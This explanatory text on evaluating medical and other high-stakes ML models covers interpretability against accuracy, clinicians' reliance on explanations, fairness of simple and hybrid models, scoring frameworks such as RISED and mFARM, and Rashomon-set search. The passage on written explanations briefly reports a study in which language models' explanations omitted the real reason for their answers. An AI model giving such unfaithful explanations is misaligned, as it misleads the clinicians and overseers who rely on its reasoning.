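Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Her argument applies mainly to tabular data, such as ages, test results and past convictions, where each column has a clear meaning. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant, yet a model with three rules based on age and past crimes was about as accurate. The shorter model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 facts wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

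On the FICO credit records, Rudin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.806 for an additive model, 0.792 for a neural network and 0.789 for boosted trees. These differences are within the margin of error. A tree with seven endpoints was right about 72% of the time, similar to the complex models. Rudin and colleagues suggest that outcomes such as loan defaults are partly random, so many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

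Rudin also argues that interpreting a model can lead to better data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

Larger comparisons now give a less favourable picture. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 and rated models on them with Elo scores, as in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. *TabAbax* (2026) gives ratings from November 2026. In the table, the explainable boosting machine is an additive model like the one for pneumonia, and a tabular foundation model is a network that has already learned from many other tables:

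| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Classification predicts a category, such as whether a patient will die, and regression predicts a number, such as length of stay. In classification, the ratings imply that the readable model would beat XGBoost about 41% of the time, which is fairly close to Rudin's claim, but would beat the best foundation model less than 3% of the time.

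Elo ratings reflect how often a model beats others, regardless of the margin. On the average classification dataset, the best of the benchmark's 99 entries had 22% less error than the explainable boosting machine. For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark measures error as 1 minus the AUROC, so a reduction of that size would raise an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.88. This overstates what a hospital could expect from any one complex model, because the comparison uses whichever entry did best on each dataset. The benchmark also splits its data at random, so it doesn't show which models would perform best at a new hospital.

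The answer also depends on which datasets are used. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that the explainable boosting machine outranked XGBoost on a different set of regression problems, although regression was the explainable boosting machine's worst type of task in TabArena. The paper also uses a foundation model to choose which combinations of inputs to include in an additive model, which narrowed the gap to the complex models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tries to make a foundation model itself readable by basing each prediction on a weighted average of similar past cases.

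No single type of readable model is always best. Billa and colleagues tested 16 methods on 216 datasets and found that the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best on regression. They found no stable ranking for classification, so a hospital that wants a readable model for a yes-or-no outcome should try several types.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is harder to make for images and text. A single pixel means little, so a score card has nothing useful to add up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that researchers have made image networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. Some of these networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. A doctor can follow the sum, but the network still computes each similarity in a way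 that nobody can easily interpret. For free text, the strongest models are large language models with billions of parameters, which are even less like a score card.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demanding an explanation can be a mistake when it makes a model less accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a plausible theory over careful testing. If a model has proved accurate and reliable for a particular use, patients may be better off with it than with one that is easier to understand but less accurate.

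The asthma case shows how hard that condition is to meet. The neural networks were accurate on past patients, but only because those patients had received care that the networks might have led a hospital to withhold. A trial in which a model decided whom to admit could have revealed the problem, though perhaps only after patients had died. London's argument therefore works best when using a model doesn't change the outcomes it was trained to predict, or when a hospital can test it safely first, for example by having a model read scans while radiologists still check every one. If a model will decide which patients go home, it needs a review by people who can understand how it makes predictions, or a trial with strong safeguards.

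A hospital with tabular data can train the best additive model and the best complex model on the same records to measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the more readable additive one. Even if it chooses the complex model, reading the additive model is an easy way to look for faults in their shared training data.

### What explanations do to doctors' decisions

People often hope that an explanation will help a doctor notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps that should have shown that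 the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that:

| | No explanation | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that such models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped. The study also tested only heat maps, which are among the least informative explanations.

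More specific explanations can increase people's trust in a model without helping them notice when it is wrong. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 93% of the time if it pointed to the relevant area of the X-ray and 85% if it showed similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either type of explanation.

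Explanations written by language models carry a similar risk, because they can sound equally confident whether the advice is right or wrong. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues gave 85 healthcare practitioners AI advice on chest X-rays with heat maps, written explanations or both. Written explanations alone made the practitioners rely on the advice too much, and adding heat maps reduced the problem. A written explanation may also leave out the real reason for an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

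Making a model readable doesn't ensure that people will catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had thousands of people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But showing the workings made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were lay people without a doctor's knowledge, and they used the model case by case. The pneumonia researchers reviewed their model as a whole before anyone used it, which is a better time to look for faults.

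A hospital that expects explanations to help its staff catch the model's errors in daily use should test the explanations with those staff, using cases the model gets wrong. If doctors follow bad advice just as often with explanations as without, the hospital needs another safeguard, such as asking them to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

### Simplicity and explanations can be unfair

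Simplifying a model can put a disadvantaged group at a further disadvantage. Suppose that 60% of applicants with no savings repay a loan and 80% of those with some savings do, whatever group they belong to. A simple score card puts both types in one category, "little or no savings":

| | No savings | Some savings | Share of the category who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| Group B | 300 | 100 | 65% |

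Knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve a prediction based on the full information, but it does improve one based on the simple card. The lender therefore has a new reason to consider group when using the simple card. A lender that did so would rate a group B applicant with some savings below a group A applicant with none.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplification generally creates this incentive when one group has less favourable characteristics. They also prove that for every simple model of the kind they study, some more complex model selects better applicants overall and is fairer to the disadvantaged group. The proofs assume that the true repayment rate is known for every combination of facts. A complex model trained on limited data may estimate those rates badly, so it won't necessarily be fairer. The result is still a reason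 to check what a score card leaves out.

Post hoc explanations can also work better for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation models agreed with the complex models they were meant to explain. They found significant differences between groups in data from healthcare, finance, college admissions and criminal justice. Overall agreement can hide such differences. If an explanation agrees with the model for 97% of 600 patients in one group and 80% of 400 in another, overall agreement is about 90%, but patients in the second group are almost seven times as likely to get an explanation that contradicts the model's output.

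Hybrid models use readable rules for some people and send everyone else to a complex model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example trained on the COMPAS data. The first rule covers people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, the second people aged 24 to 30 with more than five, and the third people aged 30 or over with one to three. A random forest handles the rest, so a defendant aged 22 is never covered by a readable rule.

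The researchers tested four ways of building hybrid models on the COMPAS data and two sets of US census data. They measured how much the share of people covered by the rules differed between groups. In several cases the gap was close to 100 percentage points, so the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. Gaps tended to be largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people overall. One method's rules generally covered Black defendants less often than other defendants.

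Limiting the gap to 5 points during training greatly reduced it on new data, with little effect on accuracy, and often narrowed gaps in sensitivity too. But it didn't make the assignment of individuals less arbitrary, since the same person could get a readable decision from one hybrid model and not from another that was equally accurate. Jabbar Zare and colleagues' method is therefore a good way to share readable decisions more evenly, but a court that wants every defendant to be able to contest a rating needs a model that is readable for all of them.

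## Scoring candidate models on all four properties

A hospital choosing between candidate models needs to see their results on all four properties together and have a rule for turning those results into a decision. A useful test of any such rule is to score a model that gives every patient the same risk. That model is worthless, but several published rules would rate it highly because it is perfectly stable and treats everyone alike.

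### An early comparison

Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, a study led from IBM, compared four types of model on eight datasets. The datasets covered mortgages, poverty in Mexico, bank accounts in East Africa, medical spending and heart disease, among other subjects. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured:

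- Disparate impact, the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group, so that 1 means equal rates.
- Faithfulness, the correlation between the importance LIME gives each input and that input's real effect on the model's confidence.
- Resistance to attack, the average size of the smallest change to a record that makes the model change its output.

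For seven of the datasets, the measurements were repeated under distribution shift. For example, models trained on urban households were tested on rural ones.

No type of model won on everything:

| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness of explanations | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Best on 7 of 8 datasets | Often in the bottom two | Among the best |
| Random forest | Good on most datasets | Usually second | Among the best |
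| Logistic regression | Relatively poor | Usually best | Relatively poor |
| Neural network | Usually poor | Usually worst | Often worst |

Reweighing the training data reduced disparate impact in every case. The tree-based models lost little accuracy, but resistance to attack often fell, sometimes markedly. Under distribution shift, fairness got much worse, and so did resistance to attack, especially in the two tree-based types that had been strongest.

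Disparate impact was a poor fairness measure for some of these datasets. On the mortgage data, gradient boosting scored 0.95 and logistic regression 0.25. But lenders had approved 93.6% of the applications, and a model that approved everybody would score a perfect 1. In the heart data, 60% of the older patients and 30% of the younger ones had heart disease, so a model that made no errors would score about 0.5 and look unfair.

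Each run also used only 20 records to measure resistance to attack and 50 to measure faithfulness, so small differences between models mean little. The paper's printed formula for balanced accuracy averages the positive predictive value with the share of unflagged people who are true non-cases, whereas the standard formula averages sensitivity and specificity. For the invented intensive care model in the first section, the standard formula gives 80% and the printed one gives 70%. This may be only a misprint, but it makes the paper's rankings on balanced accuracy hard to interpret.

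### RISED: five dimensions and a verdict

The 2021 study compared models without saying how good was good enough. RISED, the framework by Bellibatlu and colleagues, sets a limit for each test and gives a verdict. Its name comes from its five dimensions:

| Dimension | Main test | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of decisions that change when the same patient's data is coded differently | Under 5% |
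| Inclusivity | Gap between the highest and lowest group AUROC | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that change as the threshold moves between 10% and 90% | At most 10% |
| Equity | Correlation between the model's scores and a separate measure of need | At least 0.70 |
| Deployability | Time to score a batch of patients | At most half a second |

"Sensitivity" here means how much results change with the choice of threshold, not the share of cases caught. Every dimension also has a second test, such as calibration within each group for Inclusivity. A poor Equity result can't block deployment, because the result depends heavily on how the hospital measures need. In one dataset, the correlation was 0.149 with one measure of need and 0.762 with another.

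To reach a verdict, the software works in four steps:

1. It calculates each measure on the test patients.
2. For the main statistical measures, it gets a 95% interval by bootstrapping with 1,000 samples.
3. The model passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, which usually means that the hospital needs more test patients.
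4. It corrects for having run eight tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model were really within the limit. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on. A failure that doesn't meet this standard becomes inconclusive.

The correction mainly protects developers from false failures. If a model sat exactly at its limit on eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false failure, it would fail at least one about a third of the time. Adding tests doesn't raise the chance of wrongful approval, because a model has to pass every test. A model that truly breaks a limit can be approved only if it passes the test for that limit by luck, and a 95% interval keeps the chance of that to roughly 2.5%.

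### The diabetes result

The model predicted readmission with an overall AUROC of 0.636 on the 99,492 diabetes records from the first section. It passed on Reliability because altering the inputs changed only 0.04% of decisions. It failed on Inclusivity because the interval around the AUROC gap of 0.262 ran from 0.110 to 0.346. It also failed on Sensitivity because moving the threshold changed up to 49.1% of decisions.

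The first and last of these figures depend on RISED's odd choice to count changes from a threshold of 50%. If the threshold falls to 10%, the decision changes for every patient whose risk is between 10% and 50%, so the 49.1% almost certainly means that about half the patients were in that range. Readmission is fairly uncommon, so few patients would have had a risk close to 50%, and slightly altering the inputs could hardly change any decisions. A hospital that acts at a risk of 15% should count changes from 15% and move the threshold only within the range its staff would consider.

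The changes to the inputs were not very realistic either. In the paper's worked example, they were random noise and a 5% or 6% increase in age. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise users to test real changes instead, such as a new version of the diagnosis codes or different units for a blood test.

The AUROC gap can make a model look less fair than it is. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups exaggerate them because they count random error as real variation. If a model has a true AUROC of 0.80 in each of eight groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 0.057. That is over RISED's limit, even though the true gap is zero.

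Small groups make this worse. In data from a 2024 US health survey, RISED reported a gap of 0.328, which fell to 0.221 without two racial groups that had about 14 and 26 test patients. Under RISED's own rules, groups of fewer than 30 should not count towards the verdict. The model failed with or without those two groups, and the verdict against the diabetes model was probably right too, since even the low end of that model's interval was twice the limit.

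More seriously, RISED sets no minimum for accuracy. Where 8% of patients have the outcome, a model that gives everybody an 8% risk would pass the main test on all four dimensions that can block deployment, because its decisions never change, its AUROC is 0.5 in every group, and it is very fast. The evaluations also tested models on a random share of the dataset used for training, so a pass is weak evidence of how a model would perform at another hospital.

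### Can the default limits be defended?

Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their limits were informed by published conventions but not derived from them. The 5% limit on Reliability is a common tolerance for errors in validating clinical models. The AUROC limit reflects the "spirit" of a US regulator's plan and the defaults in fairness toolkits. The 0.70 limit for Equity comes from a convention about what counts as a strong correlation.

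These are reasonable starting points for comparing models, but poor grounds for approving or rejecting one. In a test on 10,000 artificial patients, altering the inputs changed 6.4% of one model's decisions, with an interval of 5.8% to 7.0%. The model would fail under a 5% limit and pass under a 7.5% limit, and the paper doesn't show which limit would protect patients better.

A limit is easier to defend if it describes a harm. An AUROC gap of 0.05 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of missed cases, as the results for younger patients from Epic's second sepsis model showed. In a group with 200 cases a year, each fall of 5 percentage points in the share caught means 10 more missed patients, and doctors can say whether they would accept that.

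RISED can still help a hospital choose between models with similar accuracy. On the artificial patients, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.963 and boosted trees 0.961, but altered inputs changed 2.7% of decisions with logistic regression and 6.4% with boosted trees. Logistic regression was also slightly better on the AUROC gap and on changes of threshold, so boosted trees were not on the Pareto frontier. However, the comparison favoured logistic regression because the researchers had generated the outcomes with a logistic formula.

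### Weighing accuracy against fairness

In *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models*, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2025) proposed assessing candidate models, selecting one, and then explaining it. They tried this with seven models that predicted heart attacks and strokes within five years, using trial records of 9,635 people with type 2 diabetes.

In the first stage they measured accuracy and gave each model a parity score:

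parity score = 1 − largest value of |group AUROC − overall AUROC| / overall AUROC

For heart attacks, a form of logistic regression called GLMnet had an AUROC of 0.704 overall, 0.689 for men and 0.702 for women. The figure for men is further from the overall AUROC, by 0.015 or 2.1% of 0.704, so the score is 0.979.

The second stage ranks the models by a weighted sum:

w × accuracy + (1 − w) × parity score

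Trying every weight from 0 to 1 shows whether the choice of model depends on the user's priorities. For heart attacks, GLMnet led at most weights. For strokes, Yang and colleagues report that a small decision tree led when fairness had most of the weight, a random forest led when accuracy did, and GLMnet led in between. They chose GLMnet for both outcomes. In the third stage, they used SHAP and two other methods to explain it, and found that a history of cardiovascular disease mattered most for predicting heart attacks, and blood sugar and blood pressure for predicting strokes.

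The weighted sum works badly for predicting strokes because only 2% of the patients had one. Accuracy here is the share of correct predictions, so a model that gave everybody the same low risk would be right 98% of the time. It would also have an AUROC of 0.5 for both men and women, which gives it a perfect parity score of 1. Its weighted sum would be higher than those of all seven real models at every weight.

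A model can also get a high parity score by being equally poor for everyone. In predicting strokes, the model with the highest parity score by gender, 0.986, was a support vector machine with an AUROC of only 0.624. Random error could easily account for such rankings. The test set had about 59 strokes, perhaps 22 of them among women, and an AUROC of 0.70 based on 22 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.82. Yang and colleagues gave no intervals for these measures.

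The choice of model for strokes doesn't follow from the paper's own tables either. Recalculating the weighted sums from the printed figures puts the support vector machine first up to a weight of about 0.15, GLMnet first from there to about 0.32, and the random forest first above that. With equal weights, the random forest would rank first. The plotted ranking presumably comes from different estimates.

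### mFARM and the case against one number

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on deciding whether an emergency patient needs immediate care and whether an inpatient should get opioid painkillers. It used 13 versions of each case, one with no mention of race or gender and 12 that differed only in those details. This is a good design because any systematic difference in the answers must come from the added details.

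Five measures compare the versions. They cover the average probability of a "yes", the distance from the neutral version, the spread of the probabilities, their whole distribution, and whether differences grow as the model becomes more confident. Each measure gives a score from 0 to 1, and their geometric mean is the mFARM score. A second formula combines that with accuracy:

combined score = 2 × accuracy × fairness / (accuracy + fairness)

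The researchers' combined score can reward a model that is fair only because it is useless, which they wanted to avoid. The correct answer was "yes" in half of their emergency cases, so a model that always outputs "yes" would have an accuracy of 0.5, a fairness of 1 and a combined score of 0.667. All four of the original models they tested scored lower, between 0.492 and 0.660.

The combined score can also rise while fairness falls sharply. Extra training on the emergency task raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 51.3% to 73.2% but lowered its fairness from 0.916 to 0.675. Its score for distance from the neutral version fell from 0.98 to 0.315, so some groups' answers had moved away from the neutral version much more than others'. The combined score still rose from 0.658 to 0.702.

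Adappanavar and colleagues chose a geometric mean so that success on one kind of fairness could not offset failure on another, but it only limits such offsetting. The model Qwen scored 0.36 on one of the five measures and still got 0.69 overall. An ordinary average would have given it 0.74.

mFARM also treats a difference that is not statistically significant as perfect fairness. Small samples rarely give significant results, so a developer could improve a model's score by testing fewer patients. RISED handles this better because it gives an inconclusive verdict when the sample is small.

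### When a single score is reasonable

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) gives the best argument for adding measures together, using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose someone's preferences are consistent under uncertainty, both for each measure and overall, and the overall preference matches the separate ones whenever they all agree. Then the overall value must be a weighted sum of the values placed on the separate measures. The theorem doesn't provide the weights, which Kinney leaves to moral argument.

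Kinney's argument supports the published scores less than it first seems to, because its weighted sum adds the values placed on results, not the raw measurements. A hospital may care far more about raising the share of cases caught from 50% to 70% than from 75% to 95%. If the value it places on a result drops steeply below 65%, the weighted sum works almost like a requirement to catch at least 65% of cases. Kinney's argument allows for this, but adding accuracy to a parity score doesn't.

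*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) argues for strict limits instead. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where one misplaced decimal point can matter more than a hundred misspelt words. With any fixed weights, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a loss on the property that matters most. If four properties each have a weight of 25%, gains of 7 points on each of three outweigh a 20-point fall in the share of cases caught in one group. Lonkar therefore recommends setting limits on critical errors before testing, and requiring the pessimistic end of the interval to meet them.

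Strict limits may also lead a hospital to reject an excellent model that narrowly misses one of them. That is a good reason to have few limits and reserve them for serious harms.

Checklists that award points can hide failures, as averages can. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) scored five kidney disease models out of 16. All had an AUROC of 1.00 on the original data, but between 0.48 and 0.58 on patients from another hospital. They still earned 2 to 4 points. Every model got 2 points because its code was public, and a model could get 2 more for usually giving a single definite answer. Logistic regression always gave one, and was wrong about three-quarters of the time. The test at the other hospital had only 97 patients and lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so it is better evidence about the checklist than about the models.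 No model came near passing, but a lower pass mark would have been dangerous.

A sensible compromise is to apply the strict limits first and use a weighted sum only to rank the models that meet them. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) criticizes plain averages for ignoring what users care about, and proposes sampling from users' possible preferences. A hospital can similarly try many sets of weights to see whether the same model usually ranks first, in which case the exact weights hardly matter.

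### A score sheet

The sheet should have a separate row for each result, with its interval and the number of cases behind it:

| Property | What to report |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | AUROC, a calibration plot, and net benefit over the thresholds that staff would consider; sensitivity and positive predictive value at the chosen threshold |
| Fairness | Each group's sensitivity, false positive rate and calibration, with the gaps between groups |
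| Robustness to change | The same results for later patients and for another hospital; the share of decisions that real changes in coding would alter |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy after the worst change a person with a motive could make, with the size of that change |
| Interpretability | The type of model and the result of a test for its intended use, such as how many planted faults reviewers found |

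The accuracy row mostly follows *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which also recommends plotting predicted risks separately for patients with and without the outcome. It warns against the F1 score, a widely used average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, because F1 ignores patients the model correctly classifies as not having the outcome.

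A row with no observed errors still needs a confidence interval, because if a model catches all 30 cases in a small group, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%.

An invented example shows how a summary can mislead. The hospital has agreed a minimum for four of the results, and each model's interval is in brackets:

| Result | Minimum | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC at this hospital | 0.80 | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.84 (0.82–0.86) |
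| Sensitivity in the worst-served group (200 cases) | 0.65 | 0.55 (0.48–0.62) | 0.76 (0.70–0.81) |
| AUROC at a second hospital | 0.75 | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) |
| Share of 20 planted faults that reviewers found | 0.50 | 0.90 (0.70–0.97) | 0.80 (0.58–0.92) |
| Average | – | 0.803 | 0.800 |

Model A has the higher average, but it catches only 55% of cases in one group, and even the top of its interval is below the minimum. Model B meets all four minimums. Model B also has the higher geometric mean, but Model A would have the higher one if it caught 60% of the group's cases, which is still below the minimum.

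## Searching for a model that balances the properties

A score sheet only helps a hospital compare models it already has. If none of them meets every minimum, or the best one barely does, analysts can search for a better one. To search, they need a rule for balancing the properties, and some rules make certain good models impossible to find.

### Three ways to search

One way to balance the properties is to give each a weight and look for the model with the best total. The fairness penalty described earlier does this, with λ as the weight. Another way is to optimize one property and set limits on the rest, as a fairness constraint does. A third is to map the whole Pareto frontier and then choose a model from it.

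A weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose an analyst has three models and scores each on its fairness gap and on how much accuracy it loses compared with the most accurate one:

| Model | Accuracy loss | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.12 |
| Y | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Z | 0.03 | 0.02 |

All three are on the frontier. X has a larger gap than Y, and Z loses more accuracy than Y, so neither beats it. Now give accuracy loss a weight of w and the gap a weight of 1 − w. The lowest total wins:

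- X: 0.12 × (1 − w)
- Y: 0.02 × w + 0.09 × (1 − w)
- Z: 0.03 × w + 0.02 × (1 − w)

X has a lower total than Y when w is above 0.6, and Z has a lower total than Y when w is below 0.875. Every weight meets at least one of those conditions, so Y never has the lowest total. Z has the lowest total when w is below about 0.77, and X has the lowest when w is above that.

On a graph of the two scores, the straight line from X to Z has a gap of 0.053 at an accuracy loss of 0.02. Y has the same accuracy loss but a gap of 0.09, which puts it on the worse side of the line, so a weighted sum of the scores never selects it. A hospital could get the 0.053 gap at the same accuracy loss by using X for a random third of patients and Z for the others, provided that both models disadvantage the same group. Few hospitals would want to assign models at random, so Y is still a real option.

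A hospital can find Y by setting a limit on accuracy loss. If it accepts a loss of up to 0.02, Y has the smallest gap of the models that qualify. Raising the limit to 0.03 would cut the gap from 0.09 to 0.02, which most hospitals would probably think worthwhile, but they would only know this if someone had checked the models beyond the original limit.

To map the frontier, the analyst can repeat the search with a series of limits and discard any model that another one beats. The number of searches grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten limits on each of three properties means 1,000 searches. If the analyst already has a long list of good models, it is much easier to measure each one on every property and discard those that are beaten.

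### Optimal fair trees

Most programs build a decision tree one question at a time and never go back to improve an earlier question, so they can miss the best tree. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, search all trees of a given depth at once. They describe a tree with yes-or-no variables for which question each branch asks, what each endpoint predicts and which path each training record follows. A solver then maximizes the number of correct predictions under a limit such as:

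|share of group A flagged − share of group B flagged| ≤ δ

The solver can rule out large numbers of trees without building them. If it finishes, it has proved that no other tree of that depth that stays within the limit is more accurate on the training data than the one it found. The formula for equal opportunity counts only people who had the outcome.

The researchers tested this on 6,172 COMPAS records, 1,000 German credit records and 30,162 US census records, using trees that classified each person with at most three questions. They compared these trees with fairness methods applied to larger models, such as random forests and neural networks. At the same fairness gap, the best of the larger models was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new data. That is a moderate loss of accuracy for a model that fits on an index card, but the result comes from only three datasets and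 doesn't settle the broader dispute over how much accuracy readable models lose.

The small trees often had gaps close to zero, which the other methods rarely achieved. On the COMPAS data, for example, the neural network had no results with a gap below 0.15. However, a tree that predicts that nobody will reoffend also has no gap, and it is right about 55% of the time because about 55% of the people in those records did not reoffend. The trees' accuracy on COMPAS ranged from 55% to 68%, so some of the trees with the smallest gaps may do little more than make that prediction.

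An older method that used a penalty instead of a limit found trees of similar quality for demographic parity, but took at least ten times as long and could not guarantee a particular gap. Even a strict limit applies only to the training data, so the hospital still has to measure the gap on new patients.

Computing time was the main difficulty. Jo and colleagues gave each run three hours, which was often too short to finish the search for three-question trees, and they trained on only 2,700 of the census records. This may improve. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that solvers of this kind have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

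### Listing all the good models

An optimal tree answers one question, and a hospital that changes its fairness measure has to run the solver again. The alternative is to list the whole Rashomon set, the models within a small margin of the best, and then look through it. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Formally:

R(ε) = { f in F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε }

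F is a class of models, such as decision trees up to a certain depth, and f̂ is the best model in that class. The tolerance ε usually corresponds to a loss of 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. For trees, obj(f) is the error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, which limits the size of the trees.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients and a tree's score is its number of errors plus five for each endpoint. The best tree makes 150 errors and has six endpoints, so it scores 180. With a tolerance of five errors, the set contains every tree that scores 185 or less. A tree with 164 errors and four endpoints scores 184 and is included, but one with 140 errors and ten endpoints scores 190 and is excluded. Some papers define the tolerance as a percentage of the best score. In this example, 3% of the best score is 5.4 errors, while 3 percentage points of accuracy is 30 errors, so two sets with a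 "3% tolerance" can be very different.

A program can't find the set by scoring every possible tree. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite a calculation that 20 yes-or-no facts allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list the complete set for small trees. The basic idea is to keep track of a budget:

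1. The program finds the best score and adds the tolerance, which gives a budget of 185 in the example.
2. For each possible first question, it splits the patients into two groups and works out a score that no subtree could beat in each group.
3. If those two scores add up to more than the budget, it discards every tree that starts with that question.
4. Otherwise, it lets each side spend whatever the other side's lowest score leaves over, and repeats the process within each group.

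In this example, the program keeps only trees with a total score of 185 or less. If a first question about age leads to scores of at least 90 on one side and 110 on the other, the total is at least 200, so the program rules out every tree that starts with age. If a first question about blood pressure leads to scores of at least 80 and 100, the total is at least 180, which leaves five points to spare. The program then looks for subtrees that score up to 85 on the first side and up to 105 on the second, and keeps the pairs that total 185 or less.

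Even so, the time and memory needed for an exact list can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of facts. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a more scalable method. Heile and colleagues save much more time by replacing the lowest possible score in step 2 with the score of a good tree that the program can build quickly. The program can then discard some trees by mistake, but in their tests it usually recovered almost the whole set and ran orders of magnitude faster.

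Once the list exists, a simple program can measure every tree on fairness, robustness and anything else the hospital cares about. If the doctors decide that missed cases matter more than false alarms, they can choose another tree from the list without training a new model.

### How much the list contains

In *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on tabular data from high-stakes fields. They listed sets of small decision trees and compared them with the best methods designed for a single goal, such as fairness, robustness or privacy. On seven measures, the set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the specialized method.

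This is very useful for a hospital with one main worry, but it does not show that a single tree can do well on every property, because the study checked each one separately. The fairest tree might be easy to attack. Suppose a set has 10,000 trees and, for each of three properties, 2% of them meet the hospital's limit. If the properties are unrelated, about four trees will meet any given pair of limits, but the expected number that meet all three is 0.08. More trees will meet all three if the properties tend to go together, and perhaps none will if they conflict. The hospital can find out by applying all its limits to the same set of trees.

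A hospital won't get a fair model just by picking any accurate one. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that a random model from the set of accurate models is much less fair than the fairest one.

Suppose a model flags 250 of 500 patients in group A and 200 of 500 in group B, a gap of 10 points in flag rates. The hospital will accept up to 50 changed decisions, each of which adds one error. If an analyst uses all 50 to flag more people in group B, the gap disappears. If the 50 changes are made at random, they mostly cancel out, and the gap shrinks only to about 9 points on average. A model picked at random from all those within the limit also has about a 95% chance of making all 50 extra errors, because there are far more ways to change 50 decisions than 49 or fewer.

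Dai and colleagues proved a general version of this last point. With enough data, the average model in the set performs as badly as the tolerance allows. They also showed that the set grows very quickly as the tolerance increases, and they advise companies to search with the largest tolerance they can accept. They count every possible pattern of decisions as a model, including patterns that no training program would produce, so their theory probably exaggerates the choice available in practice.

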